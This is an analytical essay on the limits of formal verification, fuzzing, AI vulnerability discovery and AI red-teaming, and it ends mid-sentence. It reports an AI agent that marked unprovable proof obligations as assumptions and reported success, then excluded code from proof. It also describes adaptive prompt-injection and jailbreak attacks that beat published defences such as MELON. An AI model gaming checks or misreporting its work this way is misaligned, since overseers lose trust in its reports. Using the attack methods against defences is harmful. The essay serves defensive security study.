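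*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break the library. The experimenter first deleted the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers against six parts of the library, including the ones that unpack ZIP and gzip files. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known flaws in zlib, the C library normally used for the same job. The fuzzers ran the code 105.8 million times, with sanitizers checking for memory errors, and found none in the verified code but two flaws elsewhere.

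One flaw was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. A header contains the size of each compressed item, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. No theorem covered the parser. The experimenter had described the code that remained after the deletions as "purely the verified code", so even somebody studying the proofs had misjudged which code they covered.

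The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and a file read could write far more than that. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix, released on 14 April, that turns such an overflow into an out-of-memory error.

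The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is not due only to the proofs. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the sanitizers would not have detected it if the library had returned the wrong data.

In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs and checks whether they behave the same when compiled by different compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. *Lean proved this program was correct* reports that Csmith exposed bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

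### False proofs that passed the checker

A proof checker is itself a program and may have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an old conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a type definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example.

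The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different language. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug that the proof exploited. Its developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because the proof needed a different bug in each.

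Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was more sceptical. He did not know of any case in which an independent checker had detected an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger these bugs, because that requires sending definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary front end. They matter when a proof comes from an attacker or from an agent under pressure to get it accepted.

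A proof can also add code to the trusted base. Ilunga, of Trail of Bits, used GPT-5.6 to find a disagreement between the mathematical definition of a Lean text function and its compiled version. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) combines the two answers into a contradiction and uses it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault this time, because the proof used an option that trusts compiled code. Anyone who read Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have seen this and had reason to be suspicious, but the blue checkmarks in Ilunga's screenshot did not indicate that the option had been used.

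Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency that Claude wrote under close expert supervision. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself but not in Lean's compiler or runtime. The team therefore also made a Rust version, since the same bug is very unlikely to affect both languages' compilers. Users must still trust the official kernel, which checks con-leche's proof, and the proof's assumption that set theory is consistent.

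Two trusted components can fail together even when each seems reasonable. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes verified checkers that AI agents built to confirm the answers of untrusted solvers. A review found a spurious proof where two trusted components read the same text, and the paper recommends testing such components against each other.

The file tool could fail like this on Windows if its verified check split paths only at "/". The check would treat "..\..\secret.txt" as a single name other than ".." and accept a request for it inside "/data/work". But Windows also treats "\" as a separator, so it would go up two levels and open a file outside that directory. The containment theorem would still be true of the names as the check parsed them.

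### When nobody stated the right property

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Tobias Philipp, 2026) reports on a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The collection includes cryptography, secure web connections and SSH, the protocol for remote login. The SPARK prover splits each proof into small statements called proof obligations. It proved all 49,280 of them, but some of the software was still wrong.

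In SSH, both sides calculate their session keys by hashing the same values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. When Philipp's software connected to OpenSSH, the handshake appeared to succeed because it did not depend on that order, but the first encrypted packet failed. Testing the code only against another copy of itself would have missed the error, because both sides would have calculated the same wrong keys.

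A second mistake affected FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. That version therefore passed its official tests, and only the official tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

According to Philipp's own table, the FrodoKEM proof only excluded run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, although he calls the case a correct proof of a wrong specification. The SSH proof also excluded only run-time errors. Nobody had stated what the encoder should output or which order the key values should have, so no proof obligation covered either. The number of proof obligations is therefore as poor a measure of security as the number of passing tests.

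Specifications can also be wrong. The developers of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, twice found mistakes in the specifications they had been proving their code against. Reviews for *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* also found defects in specifications and in published standards they were supposed to follow.

The risk grows when a model writes the specification. For Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library, language models wrote the assembly code, the proofs and the specifications. Its developers say only the specifications need human review, and people did review them. If the model and the reviewers both misread a standard, the proof checker will accept a proof that the code follows the misreading. Mutation testing is a partial check on the specification. If a tester deliberately breaks the code and the tests fail but the checker still accepts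 the proof, the specification has a gap.

### Agents that weaken the check

During Philipp's first attempt at ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers, the agent could not prove some of the statements it was required to prove. It marked them as assumptions, which the prover accepts without proof, and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions.

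The agent then got around the prover another way, by excluding code from proof in many places. Exclusions can't be banned completely, because the software legitimately needs them for tasks such as handling network connections. Philipp therefore relies on the written rule and human review. An automatic check could at least list every assumption and exclusion, but somebody would have to decide which were justified.

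Chaudhuri and colleagues limited this risk in their work on Signal by keeping the specification outside the agents' control. The prover agents' work counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

### The libcrux dispute

In 2026, a public dispute broke out over libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Nadim Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography, and Cryspen sells verified software, so both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute.

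Some of the nine flaws in unverified code were serious. One, in code for particular processors, caused decryption failures in Signal. Another affected hpke-rs, which numbers its messages to avoid encrypting two with the same key and number. The counter had only 32 bits and could silently return to zero, which might let an attacker read or forge messages. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026) rates this flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. But the counter repeats only after 4.3 billion operations with the same encryption context, or about 50 days at a thousand a second.

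Cryspen replied on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi's first reports. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) stressed that the guarantees apply only to verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release library, and that Cryspen had not yet verified all of it. He acknowledged two of the bugs, one of which he had introduced himself, and said both were in unverified code. "So far," he wrote, "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He said Cryspen had started making its documentation more precise.

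Kobeissi responded with three errors inside the boundary, all concerning ML-KEM. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen, explains them. One is in the specification of decompression, which should turn zero into zero. A programmer can round a division by adding half the divisor first, but the specification always added 1,664, which is half the divisor used for compression. For one-bit values, where the divisor is 2, it therefore turned zero into 1,664/2, or 832. A second specification omitted a mathematical conversion, and a proof included a false supporting statement that 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

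The program that people ran decompressed values correctly, so a full check of the proof that it met the incorrect specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. Kobeissi traced the problem to build settings that made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. He found no automated job that turned full checking on, although Cryspen's status table listed the modules as verified.

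Bhargavan, by contrast, had written that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any change. Both accounts can be true only if "reverify" includes runs that skip these modules.

Both sides changed their position or their software during the dispute. On 19 February, Kobeissi reported a fourth error inside the boundary, in a specification for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen fixed two faults in the running ML-DSA code in March. The figure of thirteen vulnerabilities comes from the June revision of Kobeissi's paper, but his company's blog had reported sixteen across six Cryspen projects by April. Bhargavan made his statement before Kobeissi published any of the four errors inside the boundary, so he was not denying them.

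All four flaws are in specifications or proofs, not in the programs people run, so Bhargavan's statement may still be true in that narrow sense. But a proof that nobody has run gives users no assurance, and users could not tell from the status table whether a proof had been run. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. He argues that the projects differ in how clearly they document what their proofs cover and in whether they run those proofs automatically.

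### Proving a translated program

Cryspen does not prove its newer Rust code directly. A tool called Hax translates it into F*, a language for proofs, and any difference in meaning between the two versions can make the proof irrelevant. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, demonstrates this with five small programs. F* fully accepted three of them:

- **A false assumption.** Code that prepares a signing key should clear a certain bit but sets it instead. The next line tells F* to assume that the bit is clear. Rust ignores this line, while in F* it creates a contradiction, after which every later claim in the function passes.
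- **Silent overflow.** Hax assumes that the program stops if a number becomes too large, as Rust programs do during debugging. In the version that users normally receive, the number wraps around and the program continues.
- **An undefined operation.** The ChaCha20 cipher rotates the bits of a number by fixed amounts. F* knows that a rotation returns a number but not which one, so it would accept a rotation by 15 places as readily as the correct one by 16.

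The two remaining programs failed the full check because of a limitation in F*, which can prove almost nothing about the kind of loop they contain. But projects that use Hax commonly exempt such modules from checking.

Kobeissi wrote these programs to demonstrate gaps in the tool, so they are not evidence that Cryspen's products contain the same faults. Standard tests would catch the wrong rotation immediately. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) accepts that Hax works as claimed on simple code with fixed-length loops and precise specifications. Some gaps are easy to close, but others would require Hax to translate a different internal form of the Rust program.

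### What the boundary tells an attacker

An attacker who can read a project's source can often list its unproved parts in minutes, including files without theorems, statements marked as assumptions, and modules that the build settings exempt from checking. In lean-zip, such a list would have directed an attacker to the archive parser. The Claude agent had no theorems to consult and had to search the whole library, but it still found the flaw within a day.

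This does not make verification counterproductive. The archive parser would have had the same flaw if nobody had verified the rest of lean-zip, and an attacker might have found other flaws too. Defenders can also use the list. The HACL* developers generated about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan reports that over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in those 1,800 lines, which a reviewer can read in a few days. He helped develop HACL*, so his count is not independent, but many outsiders had reason to look for bugs because Firefox and Linux use HACL*.

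Proof attempts can also find flaws that tests have missed. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024) say in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* that their work helped uncover a timing bug that could have revealed private keys in several other implementations. According to a news report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. When they tried the same method on old versions with known vulnerabilities, it identified them and the proofs failed. This is a useful control because it shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude at least those flaws.

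The danger comes from treating the whole product as verified when only part of it has been proved. If the makers of a file tool proved its path check and then stopped testing everything else, an attacker could still attack the code that decodes requests, the call that opens the file, and any function that reads files without using the check. The search function that Eve reported skipped the check in this way, so even a perfect proof of the check would not have prevented the flaw.

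## What do AI systems find in code that has already been tested?

An AI agent that reads source code can notice when one function skips a check that the others make, a flaw that tests and fuzzers easily miss. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built from flaws it found in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, all of which have had many years of testing. Examples like these show that serious flaws survived the testing, but not whether a fuzzer would have found the same flaws or how many are left. Researchers have to run different methods on the same code to learn that.

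### A fuzzer and an AI reviewer in Chrome

V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Two automatic systems search its new code for bugs. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built specially for JavaScript engines, and it runs continuously on many machines. BigSleep is an AI agent that reviews new changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it believes it has found. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared what they found from April to September 2026. Both systems send their reports through the same service, so the comparison is fairer than most, but the winner still depends on what counts as a find:

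| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

BigSleep's 441 reports included many configuration faults that hardly affected security, and Fuzzilli's 178 included duplicates. The service closed one report the same day it filed it, without any action by a developer, because the crash had stopped. Most likely a developer had just fixed the same bug under another report, and the service had not matched the two. The last row counts only reports that at least one fix refers to, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie. He does not compare the cost per bug, since nobody has tuned either system for cost.

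The overlap between the two sets of vulnerabilities matters more than the totals for judging a null result. The overlap was 25% in the bug tracker's records, but Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate it, presumably because developers often fix a bug that one system has reported before the other gets to it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. By either figure, each system misses many vulnerabilities that the other can find, and Groß recommends using both systems.

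V8 is a favourable case for fuzzing. Experts designed Fuzzilli for JavaScript engines, and many of the worst flaws in these engines are memory errors, which a sanitizer can detect. BigSleep has also changed quickly. Project Zero (2024) described it as a research project that its developers were still evaluating on small programs with known vulnerabilities. In its first extensive trial on real software, the database SQLite, they gave the agent a recent code change and had it look for related problems.

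### Estimating how many flaws both systems missed

The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Let N be the unknown number of flaws, n₁ and n₂ the numbers that two systems found, and m the number that both found. If the systems search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the second system should find the same share of the first system's flaws as it finds of all flaws:

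m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For V8, n₁ is 45 and n₂ is 37. If a 25% overlap means that both systems found a quarter of the distinct vulnerabilities that either found, then m is about 16 and the formula gives about 100 vulnerabilities in all. The two systems together would have found about 66 of them and missed about 35. With a 60% overlap, m is about 31 and the total is about 54, of which the systems would have missed only three.

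These totals are only illustrative, because the 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities than the counts of 45 and 37. They also depend on how the 25% is defined. If it were a share of Fuzzilli's 37 finds, the total would be about 180.

The method's assumptions also fail for software, which can make its estimate much too low or much too high. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard, and each system has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each system finds 42 or 43 flaws and both find 32 of the same ones, so the formula gives a total of about 56. If instead the 50 flaws that are easy for each system are the ones that are hard for the other, each still finds 42 or 43 on average, but they have only four in common, and the formula gives about 450.

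Both kinds of error probably affect the estimate for V8. Some bugs are easier to find than others, which lowers the estimate, while the different strengths of a fuzzer and a language model raise it. The number of flaws also changes as developers add and fix bugs. The calculation leaves out flaws that neither system can find, and an attacker with a third method may be able to find those.

### Eight flaws, however much computing power

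A general-purpose fuzzer has less built-in knowledge than Fuzzilli, and more computing power may not make up for that lack. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports a test of Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. With three processor cores and 12 hours for each target, Jazzer exploited eight. With 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing, it again exploited eight.

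The larger run never reached the vulnerable code for 25 of the 54 flaws. For another 21, it reached the code but never produced an input that triggered the flaw. Many of these flaws require an input with a precise structure, such as a valid archive or a well-formed document with particular definitions, and random changes rarely produce one. Half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

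Team Atlanta then added AI agents to the same fuzzer, in a system called Gondar. One agent reads the code between the program's entry point and a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, and writes inputs meant to reach that operation. Another tries to turn the inputs that reach it into working exploits. The agents and the fuzzer run at the same time and exchange inputs, including failed ones. The best version exploited 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities. A cheaper version, using the open model GLM-5, exploited 35 for $392, while the large run of Jazzer alone cost $3,264.

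Seven of the vulnerabilities required the agents and the fuzzer to work together. One was in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, and it resembles the file tool's problem. When a program unpacks an archive, the names inside can make it write files outside the intended folder. The agent recognised this pattern and wrote archives that were almost right, and Jazzer's random changes completed them.

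Team Atlanta built both Gondar and the set of 54 vulnerabilities. It planted 15 of them itself, and another 20 came from the AI Cyber Challenge, the US government contest that Team Atlanta designed Gondar for and won. Gondar's lead may therefore be smaller on other software. This doubt does not apply to the finding that Jazzer gained nothing from the extra computing, because that finding involves no comparison with Gondar.

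### Rules that a program breaks without crashing

Fuzzilli and Jazzer both rely on clear signs of failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. The rule is often unwritten, and breaking it rarely causes a failure that automatic tools can detect. The file tool's prefix flaw is a logic bug.

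Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the design. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in an image library called image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before the fix, and tried four methods:

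- **Code review.** An agent read the source code and tested its suspicions.
- **Informal proof.** The model tried to argue that the code was correct, with no proof checker to verify the argument.
- **Symbolic execution.** An engine ran the program on symbols instead of actual values, to work out which inputs lead down each path.
- **Fuzzing.** The model supplied the checks that a fuzzer used to recognise a failure.

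In one setting the researchers also told the model which rule the program broke, and in the other the model had to work out the rule from the code. They ran each method three times per bug. A bug counted as rediscovered if the model submitted an input that made the old program and the repaired one behave differently.

| Method | Bugs found with the rule supplied | Bugs found from the code alone |
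|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

The table's count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading, because the model found them while reading the source code and the engine confirmed only two. Nearly all the bugs in the table therefore came from reading code, whichever method they are listed under.

The model missed at most one bug by either proof or review when it had the rule, but without the rule it missed about half by review and more by proof. Much of the difficulty lay in working out what the program was supposed to do, so a reviewer of the file tool is more likely to miss a rule that nobody wrote down, such as the requirement that a search respect the same limits as a read.

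The benchmark is small, and 17 of its 21 bugs come from two projects. It also does not measure false alarms, because the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and needed only one to succeed. The grader could identify a successful input because it had the repaired program for comparison. No repaired version exists while a flaw is still unknown, so a person or another oracle has to judge each report.

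### More than a hundred errors in a safety checker

Anthropic's researchers also applied AI to current software. They found the most bugs in the eBPF verifier, a part of the Linux kernel. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, and the verifier should first reject any that could do harm. Its role is similar to that of a permission check in agent tooling, and a wrong approval causes no immediate crash.

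According to *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, informal proof exposed more than a hundred violations of correctness in the Linux kernel's verifier. One had been there since 2020 and could give a local user extra privileges. In that case, the verifier applied a sound rule about pointers to a type of comparison for which the rule does not hold. The violations are errors in the verifier's reasoning, and some may be of no use to an attacker. The kernel's developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes for months.

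A failed attempt to prove that code is correct often reveals the mistake in it. Anthropic found this with machine-checked proofs, which exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Informal proofs are less certain than machine-checked ones because the model may accept a bad argument that faulty code is correct. But when the model reports a suspected error, someone can check it by running the program.

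The researchers found several dozen places where the Rust compiler accepts programs that violate the language's safety guarantees. They also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, that let someone replace a device's software after it was checked but before it was loaded. The file tool race follows the same pattern, with an attacker swapping a file for a link after the tool has checked it. A flaw in macOS let any local user take full control of the computer, and Antipov notes that new hardware memory protections would not have stopped it. Apple has fixed the macOS flaw, and Caliptra's developers have fixed theirs.

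### Claude Mythos Preview and the wider record

Anthropic restricted access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, citing a major leap in its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence. He found a clear jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities in practice. The jump in exploitation matters to anyone relying on old test results, because a software maker may have left a known bug unfixed after judging it too difficult to exploit.

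Early evidence about AI bug discovery consisted largely of successes. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called it a "highlight reel" and noted that outsiders didn't know how often Claude Mythos raised false alarms. In tests of similar models, those that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already correct. A larger count reported by CyberScoop partly addresses this objection. Anthropic and six independent security firms reviewed 1,752 findings rated high or critical, and confirmed more than 90% as valid and more than 62% as high or critical. But those percentages describe only the findings that somebody reviewed, and most have not been, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

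Results also varied between programs. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found only one flaw, of low severity. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post by a security tester, calls this result real but not decisive, because Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. The post also weighs evidence that cheaper models can identify the same bugs as Mythos. If they can, restricting Mythos delays attackers less than its makers might hope.

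Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws recorded in public catalogues, so a typical new flaw will probably not lead to an attack. But that share reflects which flaws attackers have chosen so far. It may not apply to an attacker interested in one particular file tool, who would not choose flaws at random.

The cost of a search varies widely. Help Net Security puts the cost of work like Mythos's on the Linux kernel at a few thousand dollars for each vulnerability worth acting on. Less closely examined software can be far cheaper to search. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a flaw in WPIDE, a file manager and code editor used on more than 40,000 WordPress sites. It took him six hours, and a security company confirmed the flaw a day after he submitted it. He avoided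 heavily examined targets such as Linux, so his success is little evidence of how hard it is to find flaws in those, but many tools for AI agents probably have more in common with WPIDE than with the Linux kernel.

### When an AI review finds nothing

Makers of agent tooling will increasingly report that a capable model reviewed their code and found no flaw. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a result is hard to interpret. An agent usually tests only code it already suspects, so if it wrongly decides a function is safe, it moves on without testing that decision. A reader of the final report cannot tell whether the code withstood a careful search or the agent misunderstood it.

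One example is Little CMS, a library that converts colours between different systems. The library holds two descriptions of the same pixels, which must agree on the number of colour channels. The code checks for this, but it accepts one special value without comparing the numbers. Because the check appears to guarantee agreement, an agent may conclude that everything after it is safe. A mismatch does no harm at first, but much later, in a different file, it can make the library read past the end of a four-byte buffer.

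CODE-AUGUR makes the agent write each assumption behind a "safe" verdict as an assertion, a line in the program that raises an error if the assumption is false. A fuzzer then tries to break the assertions. In Little CMS, this lets the fuzzer detect the disagreement when it arises, without reaching the memory error. Each broken assertion reveals either a real vulnerability or a mistake in the agent's understanding, which the agent then corrects. In tests with two models, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than competing AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them by the time of the paper.

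An agent might read the file tool's code for following links and wrongly conclude that the tool can't open a file outside "/data/work". The matching assertion, placed just before the call that opens the file, would check that the file's real location is inside that directory. A fuzzer that creates links would soon make the assertion fail. If the fuzzer creates no links, the assertion won't fail, but anyone who reads the code can still see what the agent assumed and test it another way.

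### How a null result ages

Anthropic's researchers gave the same 21 logic bugs to nine models for code review, without telling them the broken rules. Pogorelec and Antipov between them report results for five:

| Model | Bugs found, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Every model reviewed the same programs, so anyone who had relied on a clean review by the oldest model would have had much less evidence than they thought.

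A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a maker thinks there is a 50% chance that a file tool contains one serious logic flaw, and that a review finds such a flaw, if it exists, with probability d. If the review finds nothing, Bayes' rule puts the remaining probability of a flaw at

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

A clean review lowers the probability from 50% to 49% at Sonnet 4.5's rate of 1 in 21, and from 50% to 22% at Mythos 5.2's rate of 15 in 21.

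Now suppose the maker relied on the Sonnet 4.5 review and published the tool. An attacker with the same model would probably find nothing either. Fourteen months later, an attacker uses Mythos 5.2 on the unchanged tool. If Mythos 5.2 finds everything Sonnet 4.5 would have found, the chance that it finds a flaw is 14/41, or about 34%.

The real decline may be less steep, because part of the rise from 1 to 15 is recall. When the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the code, the newer models remembered some of them, according to Antipov. Memory cannot explain everything, however. The various models and methods also found 316 bugs outside the benchmark in old versions of the test programs. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and the researchers are passing the other 127 on to the developers.

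A fuzzer's failure to find bugs also becomes weaker evidence over time, because an attacker's model can write new harnesses for the fuzzer or look for bugs by reading the code. A maker can renew the evidence by repeating the review with each new model and fixing what it finds. Makers with early access to a restricted model can do this before most attackers have a comparable one, and a clean result then remains useful evidence until attackers catch up. Other makers have to use publicly available models, which attackers can use too.

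## What does red-teaming by AI agents establish?

Red-teaming is a commissioned attack on a system to find out how it fails, and AI agents can now do much of the attacking. A red team has to make an attack work, whereas a language model that reviews source code reports the flaws it suspects. Because these agents can learn from each response, they resemble an adaptive attacker more closely than a test suite or a fuzzer does.

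Each successful attack is a counterexample to the claim that the system is secure. *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study of AI agents with eleven case studies, describes red-teaming as well suited to finding unforeseen flaws. An exercise that finds no flaws is much harder to interpret, because it can miss them for reasons unrelated to the system's security.

### Designing the exercise

Suppose the maker of the file tool hires a red team of AI agents to attack the claim that the tool stays inside "/data/work". Someone has to make at least six choices before the attack starts:

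| Choice | A demanding version | What a weaker version could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Read or change any file outside the directory | A team told only to read a password file may overlook a flaw in writing |
| Access | Source code, documentation and a private copy of the tool | A team that sees only responses has to guess how the check compares paths |
| Feedback | Full responses, including error messages | A team without them cannot learn from refusals |
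| Attempts | Many more than the assumed attacker would make | A race that succeeds once in a thousand tries may never appear |
| Stopping rule | Continue after the first success | A team that stops at the prefix flaw never reaches the link flaw |
| Judge | A program that looks for markers from outside files | A judge that reads only the agent's own summary may overlook a leak |

A red team's success can depend heavily on how much it knows about the defence. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the material as containing hidden instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated search for attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of its design, and 95% of the time with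 full knowledge. A red team without that knowledge would have understated the risk from anyone who had read the published description.

Red-teaming can appear to find no successful attacks because the check for success misses them. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attacked and defended in every combination across 21 scenarios, which included assessing a vendor and drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker won 108 of 945 contests according to the main checks, which mostly looked at particular fields of the defender's answer. Searching the whole answer for protected text raised the count to 152. In one scenario, the main check found no leaks of a confidential assessment in 45 contests, while the broader search found 24.

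Neither count is fully reliable. In some of the extra detections, the defender repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule against printing it but reveals nothing new. But the main check for leaked email addresses could miss a real leak, because it skipped text that looked like a refusal, and one of the words it treated as a sign of refusal also appeared in the protected address.

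A red team testing agent tooling can send requests straight to the file tool, as a client would, or plant a document and hope that the agent reading it makes a forbidden request. If the agent's model ignores the planted instructions, the second method finds nothing, but it has not tested the directory check. The prefix flaw remains, and better-worded instructions or a switch to a more obedient model may expose it. Most published red-teaming of agents uses the second method, so it mainly measures how well models resist hidden instructions. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran between the three models, the defenders had no working tools.

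### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The easiest way to test a defence against prompt injection is to run a list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this has misled researchers. They tried new attacks on twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its maker's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

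The attacks used existing ideas, which the researchers adapted to each defence. All of them follow a loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the best ones to produce the next batch. There were four families:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help most. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for language models.
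- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that work.
- **Search** keeps the more successful attacks and has a language model produce variations on them.
- **Human red-teaming** relies on people's ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

Two of the defences add to the model's prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Training a model on examples of attacks worked no better. One such defence had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, which the search attack raised to 96%. Separate filters that look for malicious text did slightly better, since one of the four limited the attacker to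 a 71% success rate.

The search attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined efforts of many people against one program. It also dates from 2025, and automated attackers have improved since. Still, it means that a single automated attacker's failure to break a defence was weak evidence of security at the time, even when the attacker adapted to that defence.

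Other groups have found the same gap. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with attacks consistently succeeding more than 50% of the time. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a joint exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The target was an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack 81%.

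Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to the systems they were measuring, so a maker might object that a real attacker would lack that advantage. To guard against this, the government testers developed their attacks on a random subset of the user's tasks and measured success on tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking and travel, for which nobody had designed them. An attacker may therefore not need to know the victim's exact situation.

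None of this shows a maker what resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could fail at all. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can defeat in a day offers no real computational protection. A claim of security against attackers with a small budget could still be true of some of the defences they broke, but somebody would have to measure the resources those attacks need.

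### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

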